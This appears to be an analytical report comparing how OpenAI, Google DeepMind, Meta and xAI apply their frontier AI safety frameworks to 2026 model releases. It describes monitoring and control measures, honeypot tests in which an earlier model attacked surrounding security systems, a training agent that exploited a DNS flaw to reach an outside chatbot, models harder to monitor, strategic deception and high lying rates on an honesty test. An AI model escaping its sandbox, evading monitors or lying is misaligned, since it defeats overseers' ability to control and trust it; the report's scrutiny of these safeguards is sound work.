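On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had concluded this the previous night, after a few days of evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then isolated its test environments, tightened network access, encrypted the weights, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows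 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted before it had established that its model had reached the capability threshold. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework supports this approach because it calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, as well as on those that already have.

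It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt. Version 2 requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It let some training continue under the new controls, and on 18 August many other jobs were still waiting to meet them. This is compatible with the text, since the halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, and it had announced a set of them by 7 August. But on that reading, OpenAI can lift the halt as soon as it has decided what the standard should be, without getting any outsider's agreement or publishing the standard first.

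In April 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, though it did not promise to. The update would have let outsiders read the standard before a release depended on it. Instead, OpenAI worked out the standard while preparing Astra for release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed the two-week pause and acknowledged that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

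On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* and announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later, it released the model and published the system card, which contained most of the evidence. Outside testers had used the model before then, but the public could not examine the full case until the model was available.

OpenAI held up a valuable model, left research jobs idle and accepted large monitoring costs, which counts against the idea that it merely adjusted its rules to suit its product. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its own safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. That claim was hard to sustain, because less than three weeks earlier Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems.

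### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra would count as Critical if it could either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and execute new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports automated tests, trials that OpenAI's own experts supervised, and tests by Irregular, an AI security company.

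| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: long, multi-step attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI: breaking software similar to parts of its own internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, within four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

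Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI discounted this result because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during this test.

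The expert trials are the most direct evidence. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, ordinary research tools and a goal. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer itself. The experts then noticed that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which it did in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in 12 hours.

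These results satisfy part of the first definition. It is harder to tell whether they amount to "many" systems and "all severity levels". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI withheld the names of the products in its own trials because their users might still be vulnerable, so outsiders cannot judge how representative those products were. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have used these doubts to call the model High. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, although this was easier once it had concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release.

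OpenAI kept Astra at High for biology. The model exceeded three of the four reference levels for helping novices, although two of the tests used may have become too easy to be informative. It stayed below all four reference levels for the Critical threshold, which are preliminary and which OpenAI set partly by surveying 14 outside experts. On a virology troubleshooting test, Astra got the highest score yet recorded by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, but it was level with Sol or behind it on two other tests. OpenAI placed Astra below High for self-improvement.

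### What OpenAI counted as sufficient

OpenAI designed the safeguards to stop criminals from using Astra to attack well-protected systems, and to stop Astra from doing something harmful that nobody had asked for.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks and added classifiers, investigations of suspicious accounts and stricter refusals for users it considers high-risk. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The comparison may favor Astra somewhat, because other models wrote the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak sets specifically to defeat earlier versions. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in Astra's training.

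A refusal rate of 91.5% would be inadequate alone, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests are harder to jailbreak than others. But the calculation shows why the case for release depends on classifiers to block what the model fails to refuse and on account monitoring to catch people who keep trying.

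To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into "honeypots", which give the model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. With production safeguards inactive for both models, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also triggered about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

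The honeypot result is encouraging but narrow, because OpenAI built the test around one known incident. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the honeypots related to Astra's training and to warn that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. It also disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol was, which weakens OpenAI's second line of defence.

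OpenAI now monitors all internal use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the model being monitored.

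OpenAI built a similar system for customers. The system can pause or end a task, but it runs alongside the model and does not approve each action beforehand, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause some requests that reach Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, because those requests carry no record linking one step to the next.

OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced cyber functions from ordinary users. It first gave these functions to a small group of testers, then began to expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw can be exploited. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For red-teaming tasks, in which defenders simulate an attack, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even for vetted users,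 Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

For these functions, limiting risk depends heavily on vetting. OpenAI's threat model includes stolen accounts and approved users who exceed their permissions, and the company continues to monitor Daybreak Blue, a necessary precaution after the Anthropic contractor case.

The Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch, and OpenAI's leadership agreed. OpenAI based the decision on the strength of those safeguards and did not announce lowering any requirement under the marginal-risk clause.

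### Would the 2023 rule have allowed the release?

Under the 2023 text, Astra would have needed a score of medium or lower with its safeguards on. The version for ordinary users had a reasonable chance of meeting this, because a model that completes 2.4% of exploit-writing tasks would help little with the work that defined the high level. However, OpenAI had promised to test the worst known case, which would include a skilled attacker with a good jailbreak. The score would depend on how often such an attacker could get past the refusals, classifiers and account checks together, and on how much of Astra's ability the attacker could use after one success.

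The Daybreak Blue version would have failed if OpenAI had simply repeated its tests, because a model that writes 92% of the requested exploits is surely above medium. OpenAI could have released it only by relying on the suggestion in its 2023 text that restricting access to trusted parties might count as a mitigation. That text gave no method for converting restricted access into a lower score.

The 2023 rule would probably have been stricter than version 2 about Astra's release but more lenient about its development. Nothing OpenAI reported suggests that Astra could exploit flaws across all software projects, as one of the old definitions of critical required. Unless it met the other definition, its score without safeguards might have been only high. That would not have made release easier, because release required a medium score, but OpenAI could have continued developing the model without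 the extra safeguards that a critical score demanded.

OpenAI could probably have released Astra under either version of the framework, but the two versions required different claims. Under the 2023 version, it would have had to argue that the model with its safeguards was no more dangerous than a tool that speeds up skilled attackers. An outside tester could have challenged this by getting the model to produce a serious exploit. Under version 2, it had to argue that it had sufficiently minimised the risk of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which one successful exploit would not disprove.

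### The unfinished rewrite

On the day it disclosed the training pause, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated back to 2023. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in May 2026, it had kept the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach.

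*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. Version 2 of the framework had already removed the 2023 version's detailed list of the team's duties, so the published text does not settle whether disbanding the team would have violated the framework.

On 20 September, soon after the new controls were introduced, an agent in training used a flaw in its environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. Detection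 had improved since July, but the response was still slow. Staff are supposed to pause a job if a serious alert is still unresolved after 30 minutes, though this alert may not have had the highest priority. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework for these practices. If OpenAI adopts the proposal as a rule, the burden of proof will apply long before release, which would address the gap the July incident exposed.

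OpenAI published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees use a model in their normal work, it may have access to the internet and the company's messages and source code, so alignment matters more. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standards.

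Outsiders have begun to examine some of this evidence. METR and Redwood Research, which studies the control of AI systems, published their own findings on the Hugging Face incident, and government testers examined Astra and its predecessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors with this access could check claims about safeguards that a system card only summarises, but under version 2 of the framework the chief executive still decides whether to release a model, subject to the board.

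OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by late November, so the safeguards it accepted for Astra remain the best public indication of what it requires at the Critical level.

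## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's release rule resembles OpenAI's. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its safeguards must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal company body must agree that they do. Google DeepMind published *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments, and has revised the framework three times since.

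### How a warning leads to a release decision

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Without safeguards, a model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To define a level, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

Google tests for those abilities with early-warning evaluations. Each has an alert threshold, which Google sets a little below the critical level to get a warning before a model reaches that level. In 2024 Google aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, but Version 2.0 dropped both intervals. Google now tests each new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and later versions if they are substantially more capable.

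When a model triggers an alert, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If Google concludes that the model is still below that level, it treats the risk as acceptable, so an alert alone does not delay a release. If the model has reached that level, Google must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must approve it.

| Version | Releases that need an approved safety case | What the safeguards must achieve | If they fall short |
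|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Not settled | At the second-highest level of safeguards, keep incidents below a number chosen in advance | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | General public release | Severe risks "minimised to an appropriate level" | The response plan "may involve" a hold |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Any release outside Google, and large-scale internal use of models past the AI-research thresholds | Added likelihood of severe harm "reduced to an acceptable level" | No release; a hold on development is no longer mentioned |
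| 3.1 (April 2026) | Any release outside Google, and high-risk internal use of models past the AI-research thresholds | The same, with a similar test for "significant" harm at new, lower thresholds | As in 3.0 |

The first version of the framework described four levels of deployment safeguards, but Google had not yet decided which capabilities called for which level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced these levels with a single process that required a safety case at every critical capability level for misuse. The change also removed the only numerical target for safeguards.

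Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) extended the requirement for an approved safety case to every external release. Under version 2.0, Google could have offered a dangerous model as a restricted preview without one. But version 3.0 prefaced its acceptance criteria with the words "for example", so Google could accept a model on other grounds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) removed those words. Under both versions, Google can keep developing a model past a critical level before its deployment safeguards are ready, if it considers the weights secure enough.

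No version defines an acceptable level of risk. Google acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis" and wants safeguards to be proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation". The verdict therefore depends on the judgement of people inside the company, as it does under OpenAI's second version. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could approve response plans, but later versions refer only to "the appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to tell who would decide.

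### The cyber threshold: from skill to cost to harm

| Version | Cyber threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations, or "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" | None stated |
| 2.0 | Drastically cutting the cost of complete attacks on poorly protected organisations, or helping with high-impact attacks so that costs fall by "an order of magnitude or more" | For high-impact attacks, the AI tools of 2024 |
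| 3.0 and 3.1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

In 2024 the more serious of the two thresholds depended on who could carry out an attack. In version 2.0 it depended on how much cheaper a model made attacks, and since version 3.0 it has depended on how much harm results. A model that made high-impact attacks ten times cheaper would have crossed the version 2.0 threshold regardless of the resulting harm. It might not cross the current one if defenders used similar tools to fix their systems faster. A model that made attacks only five times cheaper could cross it if attackers responded by launching many more.

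The current wording is closer to what matters, but it is harder for outsiders to check because Google does not define "severe scale" and has dropped the tenfold figure. In practice, Google still relies heavily on costs. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts to estimate what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could automate. Version 3.0 also removed the separate threshold for attacks on poorly protected organisations, which loosened the rule for large numbers of small attacks.

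Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. They mention lessons from applying earlier versions but do not cite a test result that led to the new cyber wording.

### Manipulation, misalignment and the lower thresholds

Version 3.0 added a critical level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. Google calls the threshold exploratory, but it has tested Gemini 3 Pro for this risk with 610 participants. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and others read flashcards with common arguments.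 The chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards on most measures, but no more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. The results were well below the alert threshold.

Google first addressed misalignment in version 2.0 of the framework, which defined two levels for models that might deliberately undermine human control. At the first level, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out such behavior without further safeguards. Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning as the remedy. At the second level, a model could undermine human control even under such monitoring, and Google had no remedy. Version 3.0 described both levels as illustrative and set no acceptance criteria for them.

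In version 3.1, Google turned the first level into a Tracked Capability Level, a new type of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches it now needs regular assessments of the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal use. This is stricter than before, when the level was an illustration with no consequences. However, Google removed the second level, so the framework no longer has a separate threshold for a model that can defeat monitoring. OpenAI's finding that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor suggests that such a threshold would be useful.

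The other tracked level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It closely resembles the critical level for those weapons, except that the potential harm is "significant" instead of "severe". Cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked level.

Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for models past the misuse thresholds from Level 2 on RAND's scale to a new "Level 2+". This adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, through measures such as dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks and simulated attacks. Anthropic had loosened its requirements for protection against insiders a year earlier. Google can still accept a lower level if it judges that level adequate.

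*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's team, considers the revision a meaningful improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and the stronger security. It also finds that Google does not explain how significant harm from weapons differs from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model had reached the vaguely worded threshold for undermining human control. Its most important criticism for release decisions is that the new governance section does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google also does not firmly commit to when it will consult outsiders, whereas Anthropic's policy requires external review under certain conditions.

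### Protections that depend on other developers

Google argues that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". In version 2.0, it added that its adoption of the framework "may depend" on whether others adopted similar protocols. Google dropped that warning in version 3.0 but kept the argument.

The argument is strongest for theft of model weights. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 41%. If one developer makes its weights impossible to steal, the chance falls only to about 34%, because the other four models can still be stolen. But if only one developer has such a model, securing it reduces the chance from 10% to zero. Google's statement is therefore too broad, since a developer with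 a lead can greatly reduce the risk by itself, and even one of five can reduce it a little.

Marginal-risk reasoning affects releases through the framework's acceptance criteria. When Google judges whether safeguards are good enough, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It can also accept weaker security if it matches what others apply to similar models. The misuse thresholds, by contrast, measure danger against a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach a critical level on that baseline and still pass the release test because competitors' models are just as dangerous.

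Google attaches fewer conditions to marginal-risk arguments than its main competitors do. OpenAI has to acknowledge publicly when it lowers a requirement because of a rival, and Anthropic needs its Board's approval if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role. Google's framework requires neither, but it treats competitors' models as one factor among several, so a rival's weak safeguards do not automatically justify a release.

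### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the model without a safety report, and that critics thought this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit.

In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, Google said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, with the next to follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. On this view, the full report was not yet due because the model was still a preview. That is reasonable for a small trial, but much less so for a heavily promoted launch, because people could use the model before they could examine the evidence for its safety.

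The timing mattered because later evidence showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though Google concluded that it was below the critical level. Critics could also object to how much Google disclosed. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* rated the detail of Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks as moderate, compared with high for Claude Opus 4.

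### Gemini 3 Pro: a stronger model and a quieter alarm

In November 2025, Google published a much fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro. The model reached the cyber alert threshold but none of the critical levels, so Google judged it acceptable to deploy.

The cyber decision rested mainly on two sets of tests. The first had 12 hard tasks, each covering one difficult part of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, while Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. The second set simulated complete multi-stage attacks, and the model finished none of the 13. This is good evidence that it could not carry out a serious attack alone, but weaker evidence about the threshold, which concerns uplift to attackers. A skilled attacker might need help with only one or two of the hardest steps.

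Under version 2.0 of the framework, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a slightly older model than Gemini 3 Pro, triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, then concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger even the alert, although it did notably better than Deep Think on questions about planning DNA cloning and about as well on virology troubleshooting. The results differed because Google had changed its method in version 3.0, which it described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

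Some evidence supported a less sensitive test. Google's red-teamers found that the model mostly saved time and rarely offered enough detail to act on, and outside testers found that people with less technical training gained little and sometimes did worse. Google also kept its biological safeguards in place, so the change had little practical effect on this release. Even so, a more capable model triggered a weaker warning after Google revised the test, which is what one would expect if rules were loosening toward what developers could already do.

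Outside testers also found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google considered severe harm very unlikely because the model solved only three of 11 tests of situational awareness and one of four tests of stealth. Like METR's reason for accepting Anthropic's risk rating, Google's reasoning depends on models' limited abilities and will weaken as they improve.

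Gemini 3 Pro reached no critical level, so its release did not require a safety case. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert level for cyber but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

### Gemini 4 and restricted access

Google was more cautious with its next generation. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first users were trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, who received the model without its usual guardrails, according to Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

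Google explained its approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) on 13 October, about two weeks after the first release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, assesses the model against critical and tracked levels and tests how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. The report also assesses overall loss-of-control risk and states the key assumptions behind that assessment, which partly provides the broader risk reporting that the GovAI analysis had recommended.

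Google did not restrict its most capable models for long. On 28 October it introduced an even stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu described as having state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities (*Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). By 10 November, six weeks after Google withheld Argon, the new model was available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

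A staged release is consistent with version 3.1, which considers the size of a deployment when judging its risk. Google may skip the full capability tests for a small release to trusted testers if its governance body would accept the risk of a model that had reached a threshold. But the framework sets no specific condition for expanding access from vetted defenders to the public. Either better safeguards or a competitor's release of a similar model could justify that step.

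## Meta and xAI: outcome-based limits and numerical test scores

Google lets an internal body decide what level of risk is acceptable. In February 2025, Meta and xAI each tried to be more specific. Meta described the disasters it wanted to prevent and asked whether a model would make one possible, while xAI proposed limits on a model's test scores. Over the next 16 months, Meta added test scores to its framework and xAI removed them from its own.

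### Meta's 2025 framework

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that capability thresholds alone can miss how people would use a model once it is available. A developer that uses outcome-based thresholds starts with results it considers intolerable, then works out threat scenarios, which describe how someone could use a model to cause them.

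Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) listed six catastrophic outcomes, three from cyberattacks and three from chemical or biological weapons. One was the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Another was the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario for that outcome, small groups of these people learned to carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta rated each model by how much it would help with the scenarios.

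| Rating | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards any scenario | Meta may release the model |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry out a scenario | No release unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and safeguards cannot prevent this in the planned deployment | Development stops until Meta finds adequate safeguards |

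A model "uniquely" enabled a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without it. This made the critical rating an extreme marginal-risk test. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would uniquely enable the scenario, because attackers could use either one. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticized Meta for not making clear whether it meant this. The high rating was relative too, since Meta's uplift studies compared a model with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

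The Center for AI Policy also objected to Meta's requirement that a model have every ability a scenario needed. A model that could complete only the hardest step would have met Meta's description of high risk, but it might never have received the closer tests needed to show this.

Meta could also change the scenarios after a model had met one. If a model seemed to pose a critical risk, Meta would pause development and check whether other obstacles remained between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios and rate the model again, possibly as high risk rather than critical. Meta's reason was that each scenario covered only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe. However, Meta had therefore not fully fixed its limit in advance. It set no numerical measure of uplift because it considered the science of evaluation too weak, and it left the final assessment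 to senior managers.

### Meta's 2026 replacement

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this document on 7 April 2026, the day before Meta launched its Muse Spark model. A model now rates as high if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning it would be a material factor. Meta also changed the baseline to what would be possible without general-purpose AI, so a rival's release no longer makes Meta's own model look safer. Both changes tightened the rule, although Meta still lets the control group in its uplift studies use existing AI models.

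The prescribed responses became milder. "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", which is mostly a change of label, because Meta was already required to reduce a high risk to moderate. The change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" matters more. Meta had promised to pause development while it investigated a model that appeared to pose a critical risk. It may now continue if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. Meta promises to justify each revision in its change log, but it describes the new thresholds there without giving a reason for them.

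Meta added loss of control as a third area of risk and introduced several numerical criteria, some of them only illustrative. For cyberattacks, Meta first gives the model ten tries at each of several simple hacking challenges. A model that succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category rates no higher than moderate. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. A working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software would confirm the high rating. GPT-6 Astra, which built an attack on a widely used browser in OpenAI's trials, would very probably have met that standard.

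The example for biology is less demanding. On BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse to give information useful for biological weapons, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. Under typical jailbreak attacks, the requirement falls to 40%. Meta says it may set stricter requirements for more dangerous models or deployments.

Meta announced the framework and a safety and preparedness report on Muse Spark in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Muse Spark was a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from the company's open-source strategy. Its launch therefore did not show how Meta would apply the framework to a model whose weights anyone could download.

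### Why releasing the weights changes the decision

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer block a newly discovered jailbreak, ban an account or withdraw the model. Anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its refusals and run it without the company's classifiers.

In the earlier cyberattack example, the model added $4 million of harm a year with safeguards and $40 million without them. If the developer released the weights and the people behind half of the attempts removed the safeguards, the added harm would be $22 million a year. It would probably keep rising, because one person who removes the safeguards can share the modified model with others. A developer can also add safeguards to a closed model later if its estimate was wrong, whereas an open release has to be safe against methods that nobody has invented yet.

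Meta accounts for some of this in its 2026 framework. For a closed release, it tests safeguards against attackers who can only send requests to the model. For an open release, it assumes that attackers can also train the model further, and it does the same in testing to estimate the model's maximum capability. A model rated high must still come down to moderate under these conditions. If no safeguard survives retraining, Meta cannot release the model's weights, so the rule limits how capable an openly released model can be.

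Openness lets outsiders inspect the model and test the developer's claims, as Meta has long argued. A marginal-risk test can also favor an open release if an equally capable model is already available for download. This second argument does not apply to the first developer to publish weights at a new level of capability, whose release permanently raises the baseline for all other developers.

The release requirements of the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models therefore matter, but these developers have published little about them. None of the twelve developers that had a framework in December 2025 was Chinese. The Chinese companies may test their models carefully, but without a published threshold or acceptance criterion, outsiders cannot tell what result would make them keep the weights private.

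### xAI's draft and its final limits

In a draft dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that safeguards would be adequate "only if" a model's scores were within certain thresholds. It had not yet chosen them, but gave example thresholds for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. The draft covered only models not yet in development. xAI promised an update within three months but published it after six.

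Meanwhile, xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published on 20 August, gave scores on five of the six tests, which xAI had run with the safeguards removed.

| Test | Example ceiling in the draft | Comparison in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 60% |
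| Hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 20% | 38.4% (experts) | 47% |
| Professional hacking challenges | 30% | 35% (leading model, 2024) | 43% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% |

Grok 4 exceeded all five ceilings, but the comparison may not be fair, because xAI did not specify whether the ceilings applied to a model's raw ability or to what it would output with its safeguards on. The second reading makes more sense, since ceilings on raw ability would have ruled out models no better than those already on the market.

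In its final framework, published on the same day as the Grok 4 card, xAI (2025) dropped all six ceilings and set two numerical criteria for deployment. The first was new and required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test that xAI had developed with SecureBio. The second, which had been an example in the draft, was xAI's limit for loss of control: the model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty.

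MASK measures whether a model contradicts its beliefs under pressure. The tester asks a question in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact neutrally to learn what the model believes. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, quotes an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model tells the tourist yes but says no when asked neutrally, it has lied.

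A 50% limit is even looser than it sounds because evasions and refusals do not count as lies. The older Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%. Meta's 2026 framework gives a MASK score of at least 40% as an example for models with certain advanced capabilities. If Meta calculates honesty as xAI does, by subtracting the lying rate from 100%, a model could lie in up to 60% of cases and still meet that score.

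### Whether the limits constrained any release

Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases, after xAI had tried to reduce the rate by instructing it to be honest. The first test of the rule came six days after the framework appeared, with xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, which covers a model for coding agents. xAI released the model even though its lying rate, according to the AI Lab Watch post, was 71.9%.

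Later scores come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Lying rate | Test | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK | Below 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK | Below 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK | Below 50% |
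| Grok 4.6 | 1.9% | MASK with new grading | None |

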